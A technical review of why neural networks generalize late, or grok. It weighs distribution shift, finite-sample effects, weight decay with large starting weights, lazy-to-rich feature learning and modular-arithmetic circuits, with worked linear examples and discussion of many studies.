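Removing a subclass from the equidistant dataset left test accuracy on a plateau. Adding back 20% of its examples, while keeping the training set the same size, led to late generalization. Carvalho and colleagues report that even f = 0.01 was enough. The plateau is expected, because the remaining subclasses contain no information about which class the missing ones belong to. If every class loses one of its two subclasses and the network guesses among the four classes on the missing half, test accuracy levels off at about 62.5%.

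On the equivariant dataset, the network generalized late even at f = 0. Each missing subclass was close to others with the same label, so the network could classify it correctly without seeing it. At f = 0.2, test accuracy was already very high when the late improvement began. Carvalho and colleagues describe the curves with and without the missing examples as similar, which suggests the shift had little effect on the delay here.

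Carvalho and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer. They say it behaved much like the perceptron and refer readers to an appendix for the results, but the appendix only explains how they built the datasets. The claim that the effect is largely independent of architecture therefore depends on results the paper doesn't show.

The balanced training sets are a bigger problem for their hypothesis. Even with every subclass equally represented, the network generalized late when the training set was small. Carvalho and colleagues count this as a shift caused by sparse data, but the training and test sets in this case come from the same distribution. The paper is also inconsistent about larger balanced sets, since according to the text grokking occurs only with quite small samples, while according to a figure caption it occurs at every size tested and only becomes weaker.

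This discrepancy affects the most important comparison, which is between thinned and balanced training sets of the same size. Strongly thinned sets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples produced late generalization. If balanced sets of those sizes show no delay, the shift must have caused the delay in the thinned sets, but if they also generalize late, the shift may only have made the delay longer.

All these runs also used weight decay and starting weights eight times their usual size. The theory of ridge regression and diagonal networks showed that this combination can delay generalization without any shift between training and test data. It can't explain why thinning a subclass and removing it had different outcomes, because the settings were the same in both cases. But it could explain the delay on balanced data, and the paper doesn't compare these runs with runs that used starting weights of the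 usual size.

### A rare group in a linear model

A linear model with only two weights can reproduce the contrast between thinning and removal. The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment. Suppose the data contain two groups with orthogonal inputs, so each group depends on its own weight. The rare group makes up 1% of the training data and half of the test data. Let a be the error in the common group's weight and b the error in the rare group's weight, both starting at 1. With the loss equal to half the mean squared error,

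$$L_{\text{train}} = \tfrac12\left(0.99\,a^2 + 0.01\,b^2\right), \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \tfrac12\left(0.5\,a^2 + 0.5\,b^2\right).$$

Gradient flow on the training loss gives

$$a(t) = e^{-0.99\,\eta t}, \qquad b(t) = e^{-0.01\,\eta t}.$$

The training loss falls below 0.01 at about ηt = 2.3. By then the common group's error has fallen to about 0.1, but the rare group's error is still 0.98, so the test loss is 0.24. The test loss doesn't fall below 0.01 until about ηt = 161. If the rare group made up 1% of the test data, as it does of the training data, the two losses would be equal throughout and there would be no delay.

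| Rare group's share of training data | Training loss passes 0.01 (ηt) | Test loss passes 0.01 (ηt) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 17% | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 9.2 | 32 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 161 |
| 0% | 2.0 | never |

In the last row, b never changes, so the test loss levels off at 0.25. The 17% row corresponds to f = 0.2 and shows hardly any delay. If the networks' delay at f = 0.2 was long, this mechanism probably doesn't explain most of it.

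The training time drops sharply as the rare group's share falls from 5% to 1% because of the 0.01 threshold. The rare group initially contributes half its share to the training loss. If its share is below 2%, it contributes less than 0.01, so the training loss can pass the threshold while the rare group is still unlearned. With a 1% share, lowering the threshold to 0.001 for both losses reduces the ratio of test time to training time from 70 to 3.4, with training taking until about 80 and test until about 276.

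The model's predictions for the rare training examples are therefore still badly wrong when the training loss looks low. Rare training and test points have the same input in this example, so the model learns both at the same time. But Carvalho and colleagues say their networks did not misclassify the rare training examples before generalizing. A flexible network can memorize a few examples individually and still get new members of the subclass wrong. The two-weight model can't do this, so it reproduces the delay in the average loss but not the memorization.

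Gradient descent is known to learn rare features more slowly. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one, with a separate input feature for each word. They prove that the eigenvalues of the training covariance are the word frequencies, so a word that appears a hundredth as often as another is learned a hundred times more slowly.

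They also analyze sign descent, a simplified stand-in for the Adam optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount at each step. In the two-group example, sign descent would reduce both errors at the same speed. The training and test losses would then be equal, and the delay would disappear despite the shift. So the delay in this example depends on the optimizer as well as the data.

Overlap between groups can explain why removing a subclass did not prevent generalization on the equivariant dataset. Suppose the inputs of the two groups have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the training set contains only the common group. If the errors on both groups start at 1, learning the common group reduces the error on the rare one to 0.1. The test loss falls below 0.01 at about ηt = 2.4, soon after the training loss does at 2.0. Overlap therefore does not explain a long delay, so the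 delay in the equivariant experiments must have another source, such as the large starting weights.

### A finite sample is not a shift

Carvalho and colleagues cite Levi and colleagues to support their hypothesis, but the training and test inputs in Levi and colleagues' regression model come from the same Gaussian distribution.

Chance in sampling and a shift in distribution can both slow the fall in test loss by leaving some direction with much less variance in the training set than in the test distribution, which is why a shift can seem to explain grokking. In the two-group example, the shift makes the rare direction 50 times as important in testing as in training. In the Gaussian model at r = 0.9, sampling alone produces a factor of about 380 in the slowest direction.

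More data almost removes the delay in the Gaussian model but not in the two-group example, where only changing the mix of examples helps. The rare group makes up 1% of the training data however large the training set is, so the test loss still passes 0.01 at ηt = 161.

*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives general formulas for training and test error when the training and test distributions have different covariances. The test error includes a separate term for finite sampling, which depends on the ratio of features to examples. This term remains when the covariances are the same, so training and test error can differ without a distribution shift.

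Late generalization therefore does not require a difference between the training and test distributions. Besides the regression model, the near-separable classifier of Beck and colleagues and the weak-feature model of Gning and Dohmatob both generalize late when training and test data come from the same distribution. Neither of these two models needs weight decay to generalize late.

In another linear model, delayed generalization requires a shift between training and test data. In *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found a clear delay on test points near the class boundary but none on test data that matched the training distribution. For their two-feature model, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob derive a test-error plateau whose length is of the same order with or without a shift. But without a shift, training error plateaus too, because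 they assume unlimited examples.

These cases show that a shift between training and test data is enough to delay generalization in some models, once the optimizer and starting weights are fixed. It isn't enough in general. In the two-group example, the delay disappears if the rare group's weight starts at its correct value, and the model never generalizes if the rare group is left out of the training set.

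In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) classify Levi and colleagues' regression result under different convergence rates for the training and test losses. Distribution shift is not among the eleven proposed explanations they discuss. They stress that several mechanisms may operate at different stages of training.

### Changing the split without changing its size

Modular addition allows a different test, because the order of the two numbers doesn't affect the answer. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. It grokked when the split was random. They then kept each equation a + b and its mirror b + a on the same side of the split. The training set still had about 4,700 equations and the training settings were unchanged, but test accuracy stayed low in all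 ten runs, each with a different split.

Distribution shift does not easily explain this result. The training and test sets are still random samples from the same table, although the new split draws whole pairs instead of single equations. The training set now contains less information about the test equations, because none of them has its mirror image in training, whereas about half do under the ordinary split.

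Counting distinct facts links this result to the critical amount of data discussed earlier. If mirrored equations count as one fact, a random half of the table covers about 75% of the facts, while the paired half covers only 50%, as much as a random 29% of the table would. Tian and colleagues found that grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of pairs kept together towards 70%. At 70%, the training set covers 65% of the facts, as much as a random 41% of the table. This is close to the critical training fraction of 0.39 to 0.42 that Bi and colleagues measured. The two studies used different training settings, so the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that the number of distinct facts covered matters more than the number of equations.

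Tian and colleagues offer a broader explanation than shift. They compare the region of weights with low training loss to the region with low test loss, and argue that grokking requires the two to be misaligned. In linear regression, both regions can be calculated exactly. In the two-group example, weights with a training loss below 0.01 can have a rare-group error as large as 1.4, but a test loss below 0.01 requires an error of at most 0.2. Gradient descent enters the training region early and takes much longer to reach the part that overlaps with the test region.

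Misalignment in this sense can come from a distribution shift or from a finite sample, so it also covers the Gaussian model. But any model that fits its training set and fails on test data must be inside the training region and outside the test region. Misalignment therefore describes the failure more than it explains it. The length of the delay still depends on how fast the optimizer moves towards the overlap of the two regions.

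### When more imbalance helps

In the two-group example, a rarer group always takes longer to learn, but experiments with larger models don't always follow that pattern. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. In a chosen share of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer, so the model could use it as a shortcut. In the test set, the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

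The table shows how many of 30 runs reached 100% test accuracy at some point during 15,000 epochs.

| Training examples where the shortcut works | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

The one-layer model behaved as the rare-group example would suggest. The two-layer model did the opposite and succeeded most often when the shift between training and test data was largest. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient, so the exceptions dominate training. At 90%, the exceptions produced about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples in the two-layer model and about nine times as much in the one-layer model. The one-layer model never generalized at that setting, so this dominance is not enough to produce generalization.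 Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Another possible, simpler explanation is that when the shortcut works exactly half the time, no single number gives any information about the answer, so gradient descent has little to start from. An imbalance in either direction gives it some information. Results from a version of the task with three possible answers and the first number as the shortcut fit this explanation. The two-layer model succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut worked 15% of the time and in 90% when it worked half the time, but never when it worked a third of the time, which is the chance level.

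These experiments measure whether a model generalizes, not how long it takes after fitting the training set. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer runs at 90% imbalance reached perfect test accuracy, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, gave a multilayer perceptron a trainable vector for each number and compared three ways of splitting a modular arithmetic table into training and test sets. When some numbers were much rarer in training than in testing, the model fitted the training set but failed to generalize. It generalized faster with an even split than with a random one. They attribute this to the number vectors, since the gradient updates a number's vector only when that number appears in the current batch. The advantage of the even split shrank with larger batches, so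 part of the delay probably came from how often each number appeared in a batch, not only from the composition of the training set.

Knowledge from another distribution can also make up for scarce data. In *When Data Falls Short*, a transformer trained from scratch on too few examples from one distribution failed to generalize. It generalized late when it also learned from the outputs of a model that had already grokked on a different distribution. The shift here was between the two models' training data, and the extra information from the first model, rather than the shift itself, enabled late generalization.

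## Do the linear results hold in deeper networks?

The linear formulas hold in networks that behave almost like linear models. In networks whose features can change freely, experiments have reproduced only some of the trends. On modular arithmetic, the original grokking task, late generalization seems to depend on learning new features, which a linear model can't do.

### Two-layer networks that stay almost linear

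Levi and colleagues added a hidden layer to both the student and the teacher. The networks had 1,000 inputs, 50 or 200 hidden units and 5 outputs. In the simpler version the hidden units are linear, so the student still computes a linear function of its inputs, but as a product of two trained matrices. If D is the difference between the student's overall weights and the teacher's, gradient flow gives

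$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\frac{2\eta h}{k^2}\,\Sigma D,$$

where k is the number of outputs and h is half the total squared length of the weights in both layers. This is the one-layer equation with a learning speed that can change during training. Levi and colleagues hold h at its starting value of 1/2, which gives back the one-layer solution with η replaced by η/(2k²). With five outputs, everything happens 50 times more slowly. The delay still depends on r, the ratio of inputs to examples. The larger network has 201,000 weights, but they can only produce linear functions of 1,000 inputs, so the extra weights don't change r.

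The predicted curves matched the measured ones. Levi and colleagues justify holding h fixed by the small step size, but h and D both change at rates proportional to η, so a smaller step slows them equally. The approximation works because the teacher's overall weights are small. With 200 hidden units, their squared length is about 0.00125, compared with 0.5 for each layer of the student, so fitting them barely changes h.

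Levi and colleagues then gave the 200 hidden units a tanh activation, an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs. The formulas still approximated the curves well, and they conclude that their predictions hold beyond linear networks in some cases. But with their starting weights, the typical input to a hidden unit is about 0.05, where tanh differs from a straight line by less than 0.1%. The network was therefore almost linear in its inputs as well as its weights. The experiment is good evidence for the formulas, but we can learn very little from it about networks that make real use of their non-linearity.

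### Training one layer or both

*To Grok Grokking* tests its theory of ridge regression on networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first network has 10,000 hidden units with fixed random weights. Gradient descent trains only the output weights, on 100 examples labelled by a single ReLU unit, the teacher. This is linear regression with 10,000 fixed features. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, though, because the features can only approximate the teacher.

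As in the theory, weaker weight decay postponed generalization and a smaller sample sped up fitting. Larger starting weights mainly raised the test loss during the delay, whereas in plain ridge regression they lengthen the delay logarithmically.

The second network had 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, and both layers were trained. The 50 training examples all had a target of zero. The fitting and generalization times depended on weight decay, sample size, width and starting scale in qualitatively the same way as in linear regression.

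Only the trends carried over to the two-layer network. The formula probably needs to change, because the network's output is proportional to the product of its two layers. If weight decay shrinks each layer by a fraction ηλ per step, the output shrinks by about 2ηλ, twice as fast as in a linear model. The late test loss would then fall at a rate of 4ηλ instead of 2ηλ.

The choice of teacher also makes this a weak test of feature learning because, as in ridge regression, the network can generalize by losing the influence of its starting weights. The experiment does not show whether training was lazy. *To Grok Grokking* leaves open the problem of proving that grokking can occur through a transition from lazy to rich training, and explains why the proof is difficult even for the zero teacher. Even if each hidden unit stays close to its starting weights, small changes across 1,000 units can add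 up to a large change in the output, so lazy training does not guarantee that generalization stays poor.

### Telling 4s from 9s

Vedantam and colleagues tested their account of the bias on a network with 784 pixel inputs, 64 ReLU hidden units and one output. It learned to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST. They removed 186 images so that a linear classifier could separate the rest, then trained all the layers for 20,000 steps.

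The output bias follows the same update rule as in the linear model, with the hidden units' outputs in place of the raw inputs. The rule holds exactly at every step, even while those outputs change. But it predicts where the bias ends up only if we know which points are support vectors for those outputs. Vedantam and colleagues instead counted support vectors among the raw images.

| Positive class | Support vectors (positive, negative) | Bias from the linear formula | Measured bias |
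|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | 195, 178 | 0.046 | about 0.16 |
| Digit 9 | 173, 189 | −0.044 | about −0.11 |

The bias had the predicted sign in both runs, although the class sizes alone would have pushed it slightly the other way. It was 2.5 to 3.5 times as large as the formula predicts, but Vedantam and colleagues use the counts only to predict its sign. The two runs used almost the same images with the labels swapped, so they are nearly a single test. A bias unrelated to the support vectors would pass that test about half the time.

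The boundary's offset grew until about step 10,000 and then shrank, as in the linear model. Test accuracy stayed near 100% throughout, and the experiment included no separate test on images close to the boundary. This experiment therefore shows part of the linear mechanism in a deeper network, but no late generalization.

### When a network stops acting like a linear model

Any smooth network behaves like a linear model if its weights stay close enough to their starting values w₀. Its output is then approximately

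$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

which is linear in the weights. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features, one for each weight. The dot product of these lists for two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. In lazy training, this kernel hardly changes.

A lazy network usually has more independent features than training examples. According to the linear theory, plain gradient descent then fits the training set but does not change the weight error in directions the training examples don't span. If such a network generalizes late, either weight decay has removed harmful starting weights or the features have changed.

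Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue for changing features. In their view, a network first fits its training data with the features it started with. It learns better features later, after the training loss is already low. They demonstrate this with a small network whose target is a quadratic function of d inputs:

$$f(x)=\frac{a}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i+\frac{q}{2}h_i^2\right),\quad h_i=w_i\cdot x, \qquad y=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2.$$

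Here N is the number of hidden units, β is the direction the network has to learn, and only the weights wᵢ are trainable. The output scale a controls laziness. When a is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its data without changing its features. The number q controls how well the starting features suit a quadratic target.

The network needs about d²/(2q²) examples to learn the target with its starting kernel. (The paper has q in place of q², but its formula for the kernel gives the square.) A network that learns the direction β needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Between these two sample sizes, the starting features are not good enough, but the network can learn better ones. Some of the simulations used d = 3,500 and 52,500 examples. With q = 1, a fixed kernel would need about 6 million examples.

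The network grokked in this range under plain gradient descent without weight decay. The delay lengthened when a increased and disappeared when a decreased. A smaller q also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn better features instead of relying on mediocre ones. The weight norm grew during training, so shrinking weights did not cause the grokking in this case.

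Kumar and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the gap between test and training loss. Its leading term contains the factor a·d/n, so the gap closes as the number of examples n grows. The finite-sample effect from linear regression therefore still matters when a network learns features. Grokking requires both too few examples for the network to generalize with its starting features and slow learning of new ones.

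Kumar and colleagues also made grokking gradually disappear by changing the output scale in a network trained on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so the effect does not depend on squared loss or plain gradient descent.

### Why the starting features last so long

Lyu and colleagues derive the late switch from lazy to rich training for all smooth homogeneous networks, not only diagonal ones, when the starting weights are large and weight decay is weak. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed number L. The starting weights are α times a fixed vector θ, which is chosen so that the network initially outputs zero.

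Weight decay shrinks these weights to about αe^(−λt)θ without changing their direction. If the direction changes by a small amount δ, the output becomes approximately

$$\left(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{L}\,\nabla f(\theta,x)\cdot\delta.$$

While the factor in front is large, a tiny δ is enough to fit the training set, and the features stay almost fixed. With α = 10 and L = 2, the factor starts at 100 and reaches 1 at time (log α)/λ, or 2.3/λ. After that, the network must change direction substantially to keep fitting its data. Weight decay then favours solutions with small weights, which may use quite different features.

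Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 97 × 97 multiplication table, training a model on 5% of the entries to fill in the rest. The model represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are trainable matrices. They proved that in the lazy phase the model predicts zero for every entry outside the training set, except mirror images of training entries. The model fitted the training entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The estimate (log α)/(ηλ) gives about 230,000 steps, which is roughly the right order of magnitude.

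Unlike grokking in ridge regression, the late improvement in this example requires new features. A linear model with these starting features would predict zero for the unseen entries however long it trained, with or without weight decay, so removing old weights cannot produce the missing values.

New features can also make a model worse. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal linear network on 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap. It soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but much later its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. The network first found the ordinary maximum-margin boundary, which suited these data. The later solution favoured a few features, although the true rule used many. When the labels depended on only 3 of 100,000 features, the same kind of network went from poor test accuracy to 100%. Whether the transition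 helps or harms generalization therefore depends on the data.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using gradient descent on the whole training set. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance for roughly ten times as long. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the rise in test accuracy. Weight decay sharpened the transition in this task but wasn't necessary for it, since the network eventually generalized perfectly without weight decay.

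The theorem guarantees only that the late solution satisfies a necessary condition for having the smallest weights that fit the data, so it does not prove that a network will grok on modular addition. *To Grok Grokking* points out that such a solution need not have the smallest weights, or generalize.

### Why fixed features fail at modular addition

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, show why a lazy network should do poorly on modular addition in particular. They study two-layer networks that receive each number as an arbitrary symbol. Because the starting weights are random, nothing in the network distinguishes 5 from 70. Randomly renaming the numbers, separately for a, b and the answer c, would not change how well training goes on average. A lazy network must therefore be as good at modular addition as at every scrambled version of the table.

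Counting dimensions shows that a lazy network cannot do this. After training on n equations modulo p, its predictions are combinations of at most np fixed functions, one for each training equation and each possible answer. The scrambled tables span about p³ dimensions. On average, the np functions can therefore capture only about np/p³ = n/p² of the variation in the correct answers, which is the fraction of the table in the training set. A model that memorized the training equations and output zero for all others would do equally well.

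The theorem states that, for some constant C, the average squared loss with fewer than Cp² training equations is at least half the loss from always answering zero. By the counting argument, C is about 1/2. Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that the starting kernel can fit the training labels exactly if the hidden layer is wide enough. The two results explain the first half of a grokking curve, in which the model fits the training set but fails on the test set.

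The earlier argument that a linear model cannot do modular addition covered only models that add a score for a to a score for b. This result is much broader because it covers lazy networks, whose features can depend on a and b jointly.

For the second half of the curve, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that two-layer networks can generalize from about p^(5/3) equations if they separate right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin relative to their largest weight. For p = 97, that is about 2,050 of the 9,409 equations, or 22%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They do not prove that gradient descent finds such a network, but their experiments with a small penalty on the largest weight suggest it can.

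They also measured the neural tangent kernel during training. The kernel hardly changed before the network fitted its training data and changed far more afterwards. With smaller starting weights, the gap between the training and test curves disappeared, but training was slower.

The explanation has two weak points. First, a network with a large squared loss can still classify well, because it can give the right answer the highest score even when all its scores are far from their targets. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether lazy networks must also classify badly. Second, the symmetry argument assumes that a number has separate weights in the first and second positions. Many transformers use the same vector in both positions, so even their starting features could help them infer b + a from a + b.

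### What the networks learn instead

The best evidence for feature learning comes from the inside of trained networks. In the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, a one-layer transformer represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. For a frequency ω = 2πm/p, where m is a whole number, the identity

$$\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b=\cos\omega(a+b)$$

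turns products of these features into a function of the sum. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score based on cos ω(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. One frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. With p = 113 and m = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next one 0.998. Adding several frequencies gives the correct answer a much clearer lead, because the wrong answers rarely score well at all of them.

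*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other group operations, places the sudden improvement in the clean-up phase, when the network loses its memorized answers. Until then, noise from those answers interferes with the general rule.

This clean-up resembles late improvement in ridge regression, where weight decay removes weights that fit nothing useful. But a transformer also has to build the general rule, and Mohamadi and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that the transformer's starting features already contain a rule that works from so few examples. Ridge regression is therefore not a full model of the transformer, despite the similarity in the last phase.

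Simpler networks learn similar features. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a two-layer network whose solution adds up waves that reinforce one another at the correct answer. It reports that models with fixed random features do not grok on modular tasks. Mohamadi and colleagues confirm that a solution of this type works, but say that gradient descent did not seem to find this exact solution in their runs. Researchers are still discussing the details of the algorithm. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reviews a recent proposal by McCracken and colleagues that both transformers and simpler networks implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders.

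Neither a neural network nor gradient descent is necessary for this kind of grokking. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) studies recursive feature machines, which learn features by repeatedly refitting a kernel model. Each round measures how sensitive the fitted function is to changes in its inputs, averaged over the training set, and gives the most sensitive directions more weight in the next fit. *To Grok Grokking* notes that these machines also grok on modular arithmetic.

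Slow gradient descent and changing features can each delay generalization without the other. In linear regression near r = 1, the features are fixed and slow gradient descent causes the delay. A recursive feature machine can solve for its best fit directly in each round, so its improvement must come from the changing features rather than from slow directions of gradient descent.

### Telling the two kinds of delay apart

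The cause of a delay can't be identified from the loss curves alone. A better test is to freeze the network's starting features, train only a linear model on them, and see whether it eventually generalizes as well as the full network. Levi and colleagues' tanh network would pass this test because the linear formula already matches its whole test curve, but the multiplication-table model would fail because its frozen version never learns the unseen entries. Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their network ended with a lower test loss than the best predictor using its starting kernel.

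How a delay depends on weight decay is less informative. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives a time scale of 1/(ηλ) for feature learning in homogeneous networks with squared loss. In this theory, the small training error left after fitting keeps strengthening features that suit the task, while weight decay weakens them. If the decay is too strong, either the features cannot grow or the network cannot fit its training data. The ridge regression model has the same time scale even though its features never change, so a delay that doubles when λ is halved is consistent with both explanations.

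*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* claims to be the first quantitative theory to connect delayed generalization to the move from lazy to rich training. It addresses the gap that *To Grok Grokking* identified, but only for a simplified description of the network that follows one task-related direction of the kernel.

Some recent experiments fit the lazy-to-rich account poorly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that networks' internal features and the output layer's use of them were both already improving before test performance began to rise. It concludes that, in its setting, training before grokking does not resemble lazy learning. This need not contradict Mohamadi and colleagues' measurements, because they found a stable kernel only until the network fitted its training data. Features can change during the plateau that follows, as they do in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. But the result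 does count against the stricter view that a network stays lazy until just before test accuracy jumps.

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) finds that the effects of the output scale, the main experimental tool, can be confounded with those of other training settings, and concludes that the lazy-to-rich interpretation has limited applicability. For example, changing the output scale also changes the size of the gradients, so a shorter delay might come from a different effective step size. Kumar and colleagues can make grokking disappear, but this result is therefore stronger evidence in their small regression model, where they can also follow the features directly, than in transformers.

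In the networks studied in *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), the data distribution alone does not determine whether generalization comes late, because the scale of the starting weights also has a large effect. The paper kept the training data, architecture and regularization fixed and multiplied the starting weights by different factors. It counted a run as grokking if the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing was longer than the time needed to fit. By that definition, grokking began at a factor of about 0.4 on modular addition and about 3 on a task based on the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism. The change from ordinary learning to grokking was gradual on both tasks.

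### How often does this matter in practice?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that grokking and similar surprises rarely arise in practice, so explaining them has little value in itself. It proposes that researchers judge such work by whether it produces knowledge that is useful elsewhere.

The experiments in deeper networks mostly support the first part of this argument. Researchers obtained a clear delay by using incomplete arithmetic tables, enlarged starting weights or outputs, or a teacher that always answers zero. The MNIST network trained with ordinary starting weights showed no delay on its standard test set. *To Grok Grokking* cites reports of grokking in large language models, but concludes that the effect comes from specific training conditions that people can avoid without changing the architecture or the learning algorithm.

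The explanations are still useful by this standard, even if grokking is rare. The frozen-feature comparison works for any network small enough for its kernel to be computed, whether or not the network groks. The linear results also showed that the average training loss can be low while some errors are large, which can happen in a network of any depth, even one that never groks.
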